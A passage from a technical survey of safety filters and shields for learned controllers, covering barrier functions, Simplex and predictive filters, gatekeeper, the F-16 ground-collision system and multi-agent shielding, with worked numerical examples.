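In the worked example, a tank holds up to 100 litres. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, up to 1 litre per second flows out, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds. The resulting game has 602 states. The finished shield refuses to open the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds at 2 litres per second could add 6 litres, which would fill the tank from 94. It also opens the valve when the level falls below 4 litres. The computer found both thresholds by working backwards from overflow and an empty tank, without being given a formula for the safety margin.

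Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield interferes as little as possible. Whenever it blocks an action, there is an environment that fits both the model and everything observed so far in which allowing that action would lead to a violation with some probability, whatever the agent did afterwards. A shield that has to work in every environment that fits the model must therefore block that action.

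This minimum depends on the model. If the real inflow never exceeded 1 litre per second, the valve could safely open at 96 litres, and the shield would interfere unnecessarily between 93 and 96. If the inflow could reach 3 litres per second, opening at 93 could take the level past 100. Any behaviour outside the model counts as a win for the system in the game, so the proof does not guarantee safety in that case.

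"Minimal" means something different in each construction. The quadratic program keeps the change to each action small, but it may intervene long before danger is unavoidable. The least-restrictive filter intervenes as late as possible, often with the maximum control input. A shield blocks as few actions as its model permits, but its formula allows any safe action as the replacement. Alshiekh and colleagues let the agent submit a ranked list from which the shield can choose the highest-ranked safe action, so the replacement reflects the agent's preferences without needing a measure of distance between actions.

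### The smallest correction now and over the run

Even a filter that makes the smallest possible correction at every step may not make the smallest correction over the run. The budget filter works step by step and pays 2, 2 and 0. With all three proposals known in advance, it could instead minimise

(a₁ − 2)² + (a₂ − 2)² + (a₃ − 2)², subject to a₁ + a₂ + a₃ ≤ 4.

The solution is 4/3 for each payment. Every correction is then 2/3, and three times (2/3)² is 4/3.

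| Method | Payments | Sum of squared corrections | Sum of absolute corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 2, 2, 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Spread over the run | 4/3, 4/3, 4/3 | 4/3 | 2 |

Spreading the reduction is three times better by the squared measure but no better by the absolute measure, because the filter has to remove 2 of the 6 units either way. Squaring penalises one large change more than several small ones, and whether that is right depends on what the payments are for. Three reduced payments may be preferable if each buys part of a divisible service. But if each payment is for an item that costs 2, three payments of 4/3 buy nothing, while payments of 2, 2 and 0 buy two items.

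Spreading the correction over several steps also requires a forecast. At the first step, the filter has received one proposal for 2 units and 4 units are available, so cutting the payment is justified only if more proposals are expected. Suppose the first two proposals are certain and the third arrives with probability p. The payment that minimises the expected squared correction is then (2 + 2p)/(1 + 2p) at each of the first two steps, with the remainder reserved for the third. This payment is 4/3 for p = 1 and 2 for p = 0. For p = ½, the filter pays 1.5 at each of the first two steps and 1 if the third proposal arrives. The expected squared correction is 1, compared with 2 for the step-by-step filter.

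To get the better average, a designer must accept some corrections that turn out to be unnecessary. If the third proposal never comes, the team would have spent exactly 4 without any filter. The filter has then cut two payments in a run that complied with the rule, which violates transparency. The step-by-step filter never does this in the budget example.

Knoedler and colleagues define the filter's task over whole policies, requiring it to stay as close as possible to the base policy, by some distance measure, while keeping the system out of forbidden states forever. They solve this with a quadratic program at each state. The step-by-step budget filter does well by this standard because it agrees with the base policy wherever the base policy is safe, including when none of the budget has been used. The spreading filter departs from the base policy even then. So the filter closest to the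 base policy state by state can still produce the run that is further from what the base policy proposed.

Zhang and colleagues call minimal filters myopic because they minimise the change to the current action and ignore its effect on the task. If a robot drives straight towards a goal directly behind a pillar, a barrier filter removes only the part of its velocity that points at the pillar, which on a head-on approach is all of it. The robot slows to a stop in front of the pillar, even though every correction was the smallest available. An early detour would have required a larger correction but reached the goal. *When are safety filters safe?* (Choi, Tomlin and colleagues, 2025) lists such deadlocks among the known drawbacks of barrier filters. A predictive filter, which plans several steps ahead, can avoid some of them, and so can a base policy trained with the filter in place.

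### When no action is safe

The minimal-correction program has no solution if no available action keeps the system in S. With a valid barrier function this can't happen inside S, but a push, a wrong measurement or a bad starting position can put the system outside. Suppose the robot's brakes still give 1 m/s² and it is moving at 2 m/s, 1 m before a stop line. It needs 2 m to stop, so it will cross the line. The quadratic program's solver reports only that the constraints are infeasible. The shield's formula gives no action either, because no replacement is certain to lead back into W. The least-restrictive filter still brakes fully, so the robot stops 1 m past the line instead of further on.

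Zhang and colleagues build this behaviour into the program itself. They replace the hard constraint with a penalty and minimise

‖a − â‖² + λ · max{0, Q(s, a) + margin}.

Q(s, a) predicts the worst violation that will follow if the robot executes a and then acts to keep violations as small as possible. When safe actions exist and λ is large, the result is close to the usual smallest correction. When none exists, the penalty outweighs the size of the correction, so the filter chooses an action with nearly the smallest predicted violation. The Q of an exact minimiser exceeds the lowest possible Q by at most D²/λ, where D is the greatest distance between any two available actions. For accelerations from −1 to 1, D² is 4, so λ = 400 keeps the predicted violation within 0.01 of the minimum.

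Their filter is a neural network that approximates this minimiser, and they tested it first on a simulated point mass with limited acceleration. From starting states where a violation was unavoidable, its average peak violation was the same as the exact optimal controller's. With a quarter of the usual maximum λ, almost no run from a safe starting state remained safe.

In a harder simulation, the humanoid was pushed at the start of each run and had to stay out of a protected area, even if that meant falling over. It learned to fall away from the area when it couldn't keep its balance. In the runs where every method failed, its deepest intrusion with the learned filter was on average 40% smaller than without a filter. It was only about 7% smaller than with the best barrier filter, a difference far smaller than the variation between runs. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the learned filter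 has no formal guarantee and that their measure of harm ignores the force of an impact.

### Barrier functions and weak brakes

A filter is more dangerous when its optimization program has a solution but uses a wrong barrier function than when the program has no solution. The barrier function is usually wrong because the designer left out a limit on the actions.

The earlier rule that the robot's speed must not exceed its distance from the wall, v ≤ d, worked when the robot could change speed instantly. If the robot can brake at no more than 1 m/s², the rule still permits 3 m/s at a distance of 3 m, but stopping from that speed takes 4.5 m, so the robot will crash even though it complies with the rule at that point. To keep complying as it approaches, it would have to brake at 3 m/s², so no available action satisfies the filter's condition.

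Knoedler and colleagues attribute the error to confusing the constraint set with the safe set. The two sets may coincide when actions are unlimited, which is why distance from the wall served as a barrier function in the first example. Once actions are limited, the designer needs a function that accounts for braking distance.

The standard construction for systems like this, the high-order control barrier function, starts from the distance and adds a condition on its rate of change. For the robot, this gives the rule v ≤ d, or the same rule with a different factor. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* tries the method on the racing car and finds that the resulting "safe" set includes many states from which the car can't stay on the track.

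The construction can also fail with unlimited brakes. Suppose a robot moves along a line between two walls at p = −1 and p = 1, and let h = 1 − p². At the midpoint, h is at its maximum and the robot's acceleration has no immediate effect on how h changes. The high-order condition there, with both factors equal to 1, reduces to 1 − 2v² ≥ 0, which fails at a speed of 1 for every acceleration. The tutorial points out that a point like this midpoint must exist whenever the permitted region is closed and bounded, since a continuous h then has a maximum somewhere inside it.

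The harm an invalid barrier function does depends on how it is tuned. Zhang and colleagues trained policies behind several filters on their point mass, which had to stay within 1 unit of the origin with an acceleration of at most 1, while the reward encouraged it to move outwards. With an exact barrier function, which accounts for the acceleration limit, all runs from safe starting states remained safe, and the return was −219.4. With a filter that ignored the acceleration limit and capped speed at half the distance from the boundary, 99.95% were safe, but the return fell to −241.4. When the cap was three times the distance, no run was safe. At a distance of 0.5, that cap allows a speed of 1.5, from which the mass needs a distance of 1.125 to stop. A cautious setting can hide the fact that a barrier function is invalid, because the system moves slowly enough that ignoring the acceleration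 limit rarely matters.

One remedy is to derive the barrier function from a controller that respects the limits. Knoedler and colleagues build it from the worst violation that would occur if a chosen policy took over from the current state. With an exact model, any such policy yields a valid barrier function, but a poor policy makes it overly restrictive. For the robot, full braking gives the safe set d ≥ v²/2, while braking at half strength gives d ≥ v², which excludes many states from which the robot could stop.

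### Damage outside the constraint

A filter can also keep its constraint perfectly and still send another part of the system out of control. Choi and colleagues demonstrate this with three variables:

ẋ₁ = x₂, ẋ₂ = u, ẋ₃ = 3x₁ + x₂ + k·x₃.

The controller chooses u, and the constraint is x₁ ≥ 0. Without a filter, the base controller brings all three variables to rest whether k is −1 or 1. A barrier filter changes u only when the barrier condition requires it. With this filter added, the system still settles when k = −1, but when k = 1, x₃ grows without limit even though the filter keeps x₁ at or above zero.

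Besides x₁ ≥ 0, the filter enforces 2x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 so that x₁ doesn't fall too fast. Adding the two constraints gives 3x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, so with k = 1, x₃ grows at a rate of at least x₃. Once x₃ is positive, it at least doubles about every 0.7 seconds. The base controller could bring it down only by making 3x₁ + x₂ negative, which the filter prevents.

Control engineers call a system minimum phase if the variables that a controller does not regulate settle by themselves once it holds the regulated ones steady. Choi and colleagues adapt this condition to barrier filters. They show that a filtered linear system with a single control input is guaranteed to stay bounded only if the remaining variables are stable on their own. In a nonlinear system, the controller may be able to steady the remaining variables while satisfying the barrier condition, though it may still fail in practice. In a simulated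 cart with a pole balanced on it, a plain filter kept the pole within 60 degrees of upright while the cart drifted away. A controller designed to steady the cart still let it drift when the barrier condition allowed only slow changes, but succeeded when the condition allowed faster ones.

The base controller had kept x₃ under control without any rule limiting it, and the filter removed that control. If a runaway x₃ is unacceptable, the designer should have limited x₃ too, and a correctly computed safe set would then exclude the states from which it must diverge. Choi and colleagues recommend adding a stability condition to the quadratic program. This condition can conflict with the safety constraint, and engineers then usually relax stability to preserve the constraint, which can bring the drift back. The guarantees from Choi and colleagues also assume unlimited control inputs, so a filter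 that passes their test could still fail if the brakes or motors are weak.

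## Keeping a verified backup plan

Computing a safe set in advance often takes too much computation, and a barrier function that doesn't account for braking limits can be wrong. A filter can avoid both problems by checking only the current situation. Before it executes a proposed action, it searches for a complete plan that starts with that action and stays safe from then on. If it finds one, it stores the plan and executes the action. Otherwise, it continues with the last plan it stored.

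The robot from the earlier example, which can brake at no more than 1 m/s², starts 6.2 m from the wall at 2 m/s. Its base policy always proposes to hold the current speed. Once a second, the filter calculates where the robot would stop if it held its speed for one more second and then braked fully.

| Second | Distance to wall | Speed | Distance left if it holds speed for 1 s, then brakes | Executed |
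|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.2 m | 2 m/s | 2.2 m | Hold speed |
| 2 | 4.2 m | 2 m/s | 0.2 m | Hold speed |
| 3 | 2.2 m | 2 m/s | −1.8 m | Brake, from the stored plan |
| 4 | 0.7 m | 1 m/s | −0.8 m | Brake, from the stored plan |

The filter found no new plan in seconds 3 and 4, so the robot followed the backup plan checked in second 2. It stopped 0.2 m from the wall, as the check had predicted.

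### The induction argument

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves by induction that this procedure is safe. Suppose that at step k the filter holds a plan that, starting from the current state, keeps the system safe forever. A new plan replaces it only if the new plan passes the check, so the filter still holds a safe plan. After the filter executes that plan's first action, the rest of the plan keeps the system safe from the next state onward, so the filter also holds a safe plan at step k + 1.

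The proof assumes a safe plan at the start, a check that never accepts an unsafe plan, and a model that allows for everything the real system may do. The earlier induction for filters with a backup controller assumed that the controller's actions always pass the monitor, but this proof requires only one working plan, which can come from any source.

A plan has to be safe for all time, but a computer can check only finitely many steps. The plan must therefore end in a state where the system can safely remain, such as standing still. Control engineers call a set of such states a terminal set or backup set. The filter checks the plan up to the moment the system enters this set, and from then on the set's controller keeps the system inside it.

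### Simplex with and without a trusted backup

In the classic Simplex architecture, engineers do the difficult work before the system runs by proving that the backup controller is safe and working out when the decision module (the monitor) must switch to it. At run time, the module only tests whether the current state calls for a switch. An error in the backup controller or the decision module therefore leaves the system unprotected.

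For linear systems with linear constraints, engineers can compute both components by solving a standard optimisation problem. Mehmood and colleagues note that no direct method exists for nonlinear systems, which has kept the architecture from wider use. Their black-box version does not require a verified backup controller. The controller appends a sequence of commands to the base policy's proposed action. The decision module then simulates the whole sequence or, if the system is uncertain, computes all the states it could lead to. It stores the sequence only if every state is safe and the last command can safely repeat forever.

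Engineers now have to verify only this check and the model behind it. If a controller crashes, proposes nonsense or takes too long, or if the check doesn't finish in time, the decision module executes the next stored command, so a failed computation does no harm.

Mehmood and colleagues tested the design on simulated F-16s that start on a circle and fly towards its centre. For the backup they used neural networks compressed from a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, a system designed mainly for encounters between two aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them come within 175 feet of each other, below the standard minimum of 500. With the black-box filter set to 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet. With fifteen aircraft, the networks alone caused a collision, while the closest approach under the filter was 1,500.5 feet. The filter could also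 be less intrusive than the networks alone. With four aircraft, the networks kept them 5,342 feet apart, while the filter let them pass at 1,600 feet on much straighter paths.

The initial stored plan has every aircraft fly in clockwise circles forever, which is safe but gets none of them across. A second theorem, on transparency, states that the base policy keeps full control when each of its actions leaves some safe plan available, the backup controller finds such a plan whenever one exists, and the decision module accepts it. The neural networks in the F-16 simulation have no such guarantee.

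Safety now depends entirely on the check, so a small mistake in it matters. In another simulation, robots had to stay at least 1.7 units apart. The decision module accepted a plan if it kept this distance throughout and ended with the robots moving in straight lines that never cross. But robots can come too close without crossing paths. Suppose one robot moves along a line at 2 units per second, and another is 10 units ahead, 1 unit to the side, and moving directly away from the line at 0.1 units per second. Their paths don't cross, yet after five seconds they are only 1.5 units apart. This error did not appear in the run with twelve robots, where the smallest separation was 1.724. The F-16 check avoids it by requiring the distance between every pair to be growing at the end of the plan. Once the distance between two aircraft in straight flight at constant speed starts to grow, it keeps growing.

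Checking whole plans also takes time. On a laptop, the F-16 simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time per aircraft. If the laptop simulated fifteen aircraft one after another, it could simulate only about seven seconds of flight for each in the two seconds between decisions.

### The predictive safety filter

Where black-box Simplex accepts or rejects a plan that another component has made, a predictive safety filter searches for the plan itself. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, let the filter solve this problem at every step:

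minimise ‖a₀ − âₜ‖ over a₀, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁,

subject to x₀ = sₜ, xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, aᵢ), all states and actions within their limits, and xₙ ∈ T.

The filter plans n actions ahead, and the plan must end in the terminal set T. Only the first action has to resemble the proposal, because the others serve to prove that a safe continuation exists. In second 3 of the robot example, this filter would use the spare 0.2 m to make a smaller correction, braking at 0.9 m/s² instead of 1. The robot could then brake fully for a second, lose its last 0.1 m/s in the next, and stop just at the wall.

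Engineers must verify the terminal set and its controller in advance, and they need a bound on the model's error. If the problem has no solution at some step, the filter solves it again with a horizon of n − 1. If the model is exact, a solution exists because the rest of the previous plan solves this shorter problem. After n failures in a row, the system has reached the terminal set, and the terminal controller takes over.

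With an inexact model, the real state drifts away from the plan. The filter therefore plans with limits that get tighter at each step ahead, which leaves room for later corrections. The limits at step i shrink by the fraction

εᵢ = ε(1 − √ρⁱ)/(1 − √ρ),

where ε sets the size of the margin and ρ, between 0 and 1, describes how quickly feedback can remove a deviation. With the values from the paper's experiment, ε = 0.02 and ρ = 0.99, the limits are 2% tighter one step ahead and 38% tighter twenty steps ahead. Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that for any such margin there is a small enough model error for which the system stays safe with a chosen probability, provided that the first problem has a solution.

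In the experiment, a learning controller had to swing a simulated pendulum upright, to 180 degrees, without passing 185. The terminal set contained slow swings within 30 degrees of hanging straight down, where the motor can switch off. The filter therefore let the pendulum rise only if it could also bring the pendulum back down. The filter intervened less as the model improved, and after eight attempts totaling 30 seconds, the controller succeeded without a violation, whereas the same controller overshot without the filter.

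The proof shows that a solution exists, but the solver must still find it in time. If the solver failed, the filter could execute the old plan if the model were exact. With an inexact model, the proof relies on adjusting the plan to the state the system has reached. A solver failure is therefore more serious than in black-box Simplex, where the stored commands have already been checked against every disturbance in the model. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, acknowledge that even minor deviations from the model can make the filter fail. They add a second planning problem with softened constraints. This problem always has a solution, which steers the system back to a state where the original problem can be solved again.

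Most predictive filters use either physics-based models or statistical models that scale poorly to large amounts of data. Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues instead use a group of neural networks and restrict plans to regions where the networks' predictions agree (*Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, 2026). They report far safer exploration than earlier filters with neural networks, but their proof does not fully apply to the simplified version they tested. Errors in the predicted trajectory remain a general limit of these methods.

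### Choosing when to switch

The filter in the robot example checks only whether the robot could brake safely one second from now. This is too cautious when stopping is unsafe only for a while. Suppose a vehicle with the same brakes is moving at 2 m/s, 3 m before a railway crossing that is 4 m long, and no train is due. If it holds its speed for one or two seconds and then brakes, it stops on the tracks, but if it brakes after three seconds, it stops 1 m beyond them. A filter that checks only the one-second option stops the vehicle before the crossing, although driving on is safe.

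gatekeeper, a method from the University of Michigan, searches over the time of the switch. It simulates the base policy for T seconds followed by the backup controller, for many values of T, and accepts the plans that stay safe and reach the backup set. In the original version it then commits to the plan with the longest T. Engineers have to verify only the backup set and its controller in advance. The manoeuvres that lead there need no proof, as *Autonomy Architectures for Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Under Budget Constraints* (2025) points out, because the check discards the unsafe ones. If no value of T works, the vehicle keeps following the plan it committed to earlier. On the tracks, that plan is to drive on.

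*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares gatekeeper with two related methods. Model predictive shielding checks only a switch to the backup after one update interval, like the filter in the robot example. A backup barrier function measures how much margin the backup manoeuvre would have from the current state, and changes the proposed action to preserve that margin. The paper proves that gatekeeper lets the base policy act in every state where model predictive shielding does, and often in more states.

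In one of their simulations, a robot had to get through a hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway kept sweeping along it at twice the robot's top speed. The robot's only refuge was a pocket in the side wall. In another, a car drove along a clear lane, and its backup manoeuvre was to change to an empty lane beyond a moving vehicle.

| Filter | Hallway: time under base policy | Hallway: goal reached | Highway: time under base policy |
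|---|---|---|---|
| Backup barrier function | 28.8% | No | 60.8% |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | No | 67.5% |
| gatekeeper | 87.5% | Yes | 100% |

With the other two filters, the robot kept retreating to the pocket. The results are averages over five runs in situations that suit gatekeeper well, and one of gatekeeper's developers co-wrote the comparison. Gatekeeper's advantage also depends on a long forecast. In the hallway, it evaluated up to 10 seconds of the base policy and 12 seconds of backup, which required predicting the obstacle's position up to 22 seconds ahead. With a short search horizon, gatekeeper behaves almost like model predictive shielding.

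### Formation flight

Agrawal and Panagou (2025), in *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper*, calculate how much performance the method can lose. Let L measure, at each moment, how far a trajectory departs from the one the base policy wants, with L = 0 if they coincide. The cost of a plan is L added up over the planning horizon T_H. Until the switch at time t_s, the plan follows the base policy and costs nothing. For a plan made at time t, the total is therefore

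B = ∫ L dτ, from t_s to t + T_H.

No trajectory can cost less than zero, so the plan is at most B worse than the best safe one. For example, if the horizon is 10 seconds, the switch comes after 7, and L is 0.2 per second for the remaining 3, then B is 0.6. The filter can calculate this bound in flight. The bound is loose when every safe trajectory must depart from the base policy, because it compares the plan with a zero-cost trajectory that may not exist. It also covers only one planning step, not the whole flight.

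Agrawal and Panagou tested gatekeeper in a simulation in which a lead aircraft and two followers flew in formation through 24 weapon engagement zones. The aircraft could not stop, since their speed had to stay between 0.8 and 1.0 units, so the followers' backup was to join the leader's path, which a planner had computed beforehand and shown to be safe. They compared gatekeeper with a barrier filter and with a general solver that optimised the whole trajectory over a short horizon.

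Only gatekeeper kept all the aircraft out of the zones. It took 3.61 seconds of computation in total, compared with 9.49 for the barrier filter and 302.65 for the solver, and kept the aircraft about as close to their intended positions as the solver did. That total excludes roughly 13 seconds for planning the leader's path. The barrier filter was at a disadvantage because its functions might not have been valid barrier functions for aircraft with such limits. The study also covered only one simulated scenario, and nothing in it prevented the aircraft from hitting each other.

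Vielmetti, Agrawal and Panagou (2025), in *Multi-Agent gatekeeper*, add this constraint. Each aircraft announces the plan it has committed to, and the others treat it as a moving obstacle. Vielmetti et al. report no collisions in 100 randomised simulations. Their proof assumes that every aircraft receives all plans without delay and that no two aircraft update at the same time. The distributed Simplex architecture also extends backup plans to several agents.

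### The record of the F-16 system

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which saved the unconscious student pilot in 2016, is the best-known system in service that performs a backup manoeuvre. It predicts crashes by comparing the aircraft's satellite position with a digital map of the terrain. Air Combat Command requires it to activate only when necessary to prevent a collision with the ground, which leaves little time. If the student's aircraft had kept falling at the same rate for three more seconds, it would have lost most of the height at which it recovered.

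According to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024), pilots flying intact aircraft into the ground account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that testers flew 141 hours with Auto GCAS and triggered about 1,600 automatic recoveries before it entered service. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Both pages are undated, so one count may be older.

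These are strong results for a filter that has flown on operational aircraft for more than a decade. But both counts come from organisations that helped develop the system. They also include only the successes, so they don't show how many crashes the system failed to prevent or how often it took control needlessly. Supporting the laboratory's claim that the system can prevent 98% of such crashes would require those figures too.

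### When stopping is not safe

An F-16 that has pulled up is safe only for the moment. The simulated F-16s circle indefinitely, but real aircraft would run out of fuel, and the leader's path in the formation flight also ends. In practice, such plans give a person time to take over, as Mehmood and colleagues note about the circling aircraft. They also mention a car that pulls over and a drone that lands, which are closer to a permanent safe state.

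Software agents often can't stop safely partway through a task. An agent that stops halfway through moving a company's records may leave customers locked out of both the old system and the new one. A selling agent that stops after taking a customer's money may leave the customer without the goods. A filter for such agents can't use "do nothing" as its backup plan, although many blocking filters do.

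Sometimes another backup plan works. Suppose a shop must deliver or refund within 30 minutes of payment, and a refund takes 5 minutes. A filter can let the agent accept the money because the agent can still safely refund it. As with gatekeeper's switching time, the agent may then try to deliver for up to 25 minutes before the filter starts the refund. In the records example, the filter could require a complete copy of the old system before the first change and reserve enough time to restore it.

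These backup plans depend on services the filter doesn't control. A robot can stop with its own brakes, but an agent needs a bank to refund a payment. If the bank may take a day, no plan meets the 30-minute limit, so the filter must refuse the original payment. Handing the problem to a person has the same weakness, because the plan is safe only if someone is sure to respond in time.

The induction also needs a safe initial plan. A robot at rest has one, but an agent that takes over discharges at a busy hospital starts with patients already in beds and others waiting. If every available course breaks some rule, the induction has no base case. The filter can then at best choose the least harmful course, or use a learned recovery policy without this guarantee.

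A backup plan is even harder to verify when its safety depends on how people react. An agent that has sent a false warning to a thousand people can send a correction, but nobody can verify beforehand that all of them will read and believe it. A strict filter would therefore have to block every warning that might be false, including those that turn out to be true. The designer can instead require the agent to send a correction within a minute of the error's discovery. A filter can check that rule because it concerns only what the agent does, but people may act on the warning before the correction arrives.

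## Filtering the joint actions of several agents

Two robots face each other on a track, 2 m apart. The first proposes to drive forward at 2 m/s and the second at 1 m/s, which would close the gap at 3 m/s. The barrier condition from the robot-and-wall example limits the closing speed in m/s to the remaining distance in metres, so the two speeds may add up to at most 2 m/s. The condition does not determine which robot has to slow down.

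A central filter receives both proposals. If a and b are the two speeds, it solves

minimise (a − 2)² + (b − 1)², subject to a + b ≤ 2.

It takes 0.5 m/s from each robot and returns 1.5 and 0.5, a total squared correction of 0.5.

If the robots can't communicate, neither knows what the other proposes. They can still agree beforehand to share the allowance equally, so that neither drives faster than 1 m/s. Both then drive at 1 m/s, and only the first robot's speed is reduced. Without an agreement, each robot has to assume the other might drive at full speed. If full speed is 2 m/s, that uses up the allowance and neither robot may move.

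| Filter | What each robot relies on | Speeds | Squared correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | Both proposals | 1.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Equal split | An agreement made in advance | 1 and 1 | 1 |
| Worst case | Nothing about the other robot except its top speed | 0 and 0 | 5 |

The equal split does worse than the central filter because the set of safe joint actions is not a product. In a product set, each agent has its own list of permitted actions, and every combination from the lists belongs to the set. Here the pairs (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both safe, but a product set that contains both must also contain (2, 2), which is unsafe because it closes the gap at 4 m/s. Most rules about several agents also produce sets that are not products, since a distance, a right of way or a shared budget makes one agent's limit depend on what another does.

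On a graph with one robot's speed along each axis, the safe pairs of speeds fill a triangle with an area of 2. Separate speed limits allow a rectangle, and the largest rectangle that fits inside the triangle is a square with an area of 1, so even the best fixed split excludes half of the safe joint actions. One of these is (2, 0), where the first robot drives at full speed while the second stands still. Limits of 1.5 and 0.5 would have matched the central filter's answer, but only for these proposals. If the robots had proposed 1 and 2 instead, the same limits would have allowed only 1 and 0.5, leaving a quarter of the allowance unused.

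### One filter for the whole team

*Safe multi-agent motion planning via filtered reinforcement learning* (Vinod, Safaoui and colleagues, 2022) presents a central filter for small drones. Each drone has a learned base policy that can fly it alone among fixed obstacles. A quadratic program, the multi-agent version of the one for a single robot, then adjusts all the drones' accelerations together. Training is simpler because the policy doesn't have to learn about other drones. It took about nine hours.

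The program gives each drone a weight, which determines how much it yields. If the first robot on the track had a weight of 3 and the second a weight of 1, the filter would slow the first by 0.25 m/s and the second by 0.75 m/s.

Even this central filter excludes some safe joint actions. A rule that two drones must stay apart is hard to optimise directly, because each may pass the other on either side. Vinod and colleagues replace it with a linear rule that requires the drones, for the next two seconds, to keep enough distance along the line that connects them now. This rule prevents them from circling round each other at a safe distance and swapping sides within those two seconds.

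In a test with six drones in a 3 m by 3 m space, the policy and filter together took less than 0.1 seconds per step. The drones reached their targets in 27.1 seconds, compared with 60 seconds when a simple proportional controller replaced the learned policy. The proof of safety assumes that the quadratic program has a solution at every step. For drones that follow the paper's simple motion model, Vinod and colleagues prove that each constraint can always be satisfied on its own, but not that all of them can be satisfied at once.

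When actions are discrete, a central shield can also filter joint actions. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) extends the single-agent shield to joint actions. Its shield replaces an unsafe joint action with a safe one that changes as few agents' actions as possible. For the robots on the track, it would slow only one, giving either 1 and 1 or 2 and 0, whereas the quadratic program slowed both.

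In the worked example, a blue agent is directly to the left of an orange one in a corridor. Each can move left, move right or stay. Three of the nine joint actions cause a collision: blue stays while orange moves left, blue moves right while orange stays, or they move towards each other. If blue proposes to stay and orange proposes to move left, the shield makes orange stay and leaves blue's action unchanged. It also gives orange a penalty so that the learning algorithm can learn that the proposal was unsafe.

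The computation needed for such a shield grows exponentially with the number of agents. With five actions each, two agents have 25 joint actions and ten agents have almost 10 million. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues therefore also propose factored shields. Each covers one part of the state space and the agents currently in it, and agents join or leave a shield as they move. A factored shield still checks joint actions, so nearby agents can coordinate through it. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) object in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* that this greatly reduces the computation only if few agents interact. If most of the agents gather in one part, its shield has to handle all of them together.

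### Splitting each pair's constraint

Li Wang, Aaron Ames and Magnus Egerstedt developed barrier certificates for robot teams, which use one barrier function for each pair of robots instead of one for the whole team. Mehmood, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, use this approach for a flock of robots that must stay at least D apart. If two robots are a distance d apart, approach each other at speed v and can each brake at A, their barrier function is

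h = √(4A(d − D)) − v.

The square root is the highest closing speed from which the pair can still stop in time if both brake fully. With the paper's values, A = 5 and D = 2, robots 3.25 units apart may approach each other at up to 5 units per second, which is the closing speed when both drive straight at each other at their top speed of 2.5.

The barrier condition for a pair of robots is a linear limit on their accelerations a and b, P·a + Q·b ≤ c, where P, Q and c depend on the robots' current positions and velocities. Mehmood and colleagues split this limit equally, as in the track example. The pair's condition holds if the first robot keeps P·a ≤ c/2 and the second keeps Q·b ≤ c/2. They acknowledge that the split can restrict the robots more than necessary, but accept this because the robots would otherwise have to exchange several rounds of messages at each step.

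Each robot then needs the exact positions and velocities of all robots within its sensing range, but not their proposals. The range must be long enough for a robot to react to another that has just entered it. For this flock the minimum is 3.75 units, and the simulation uses 4. The robots must also act at the same moments and follow the same rule, because each robot in a pair does only half of the work.

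In the distributed Simplex architecture, every robot has its own base policy, backup controller and decision module. The module checks whether any barrier function could become negative over the next time step if the robot executed its base policy's proposed action and its neighbours issued the worst possible commands. If so, the backup controller takes over. Within the robot's half of each constraint, this controller moves the robot away from danger as fast as it can, rather than making the smallest correction, and gives the most weight to the neighbours with which the margin is smallest.

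Mehmood and colleagues ran 100 simulations of 15 robots with a base policy that imitates flocking birds. On its own, the base policy often brought robots closer together than permitted. With the distributed filter this never happened, and the robots spent only 3.44% of their time under the backup controller. When the backup controller ran all the time, the robots stayed safe but the flock broke apart.

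### Turning a central shield into local ones

For a shield, splitting the constraint means giving each agent its own list of permitted actions. In the corridor example, six of the nine joint actions are safe. In the largest product set of safe joint actions, blue may move left or stay and orange may stay or move right, which gives four combinations. This excludes the two safe joint actions in which both agents move in the same direction. Those are safe only if both agents move, and neither can be sure that the other will.

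Daniel Melcer, Christopher Amato and Stavros Tripakis published a general procedure for this decomposition in 2022. As Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) describe it in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the procedure starts from one joint action known to be safe, then adds actions to each agent's list. It adds an action only if every resulting combination is safe and each agent can still work out the shield's next state from what it observes. The agents don't need to communicate at run time.

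The starting point can affect what the lists contain. From "both stay", the procedure can reach the four combinations above. From "both move right", it can give blue all three actions, but orange must then always move right, so the lists allow only three combinations.

Agents that see only part of their surroundings lose more of their permitted actions. In *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Yang and Yoshida (2026) give each agent a memory of all the situations that fit what it has seen so far. The agent may take an action only if the shield permits it in all of these situations. If no action qualifies, the shield has failed, because no action is certain to be safe.

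They tested this on a 4-by-4 grid with nine blocked cells. The agents chose at random among their permitted actions. The table gives the results for their least restrictive shield.

| Agents | How far each agent sees | Runs with a collision | Runs with a shield failure | Runs in which all reached their targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No shield | 72.7% | 0% | 27.3% |
| 2 | 2 cells | 0% | 0% | 92.9% |
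| 2 | 1 cell | 0% | 0% | 90.6% |
| 2 | Nothing | 0% | 32.5% | 29.5% |
| 3 | No shield | 96.9% | 0% | 3.1% |
| 3 | 2 cells | 0% | 2.2% | 53.3% |
| 3 | 1 cell | 0% | 41.4% | 25.6% |

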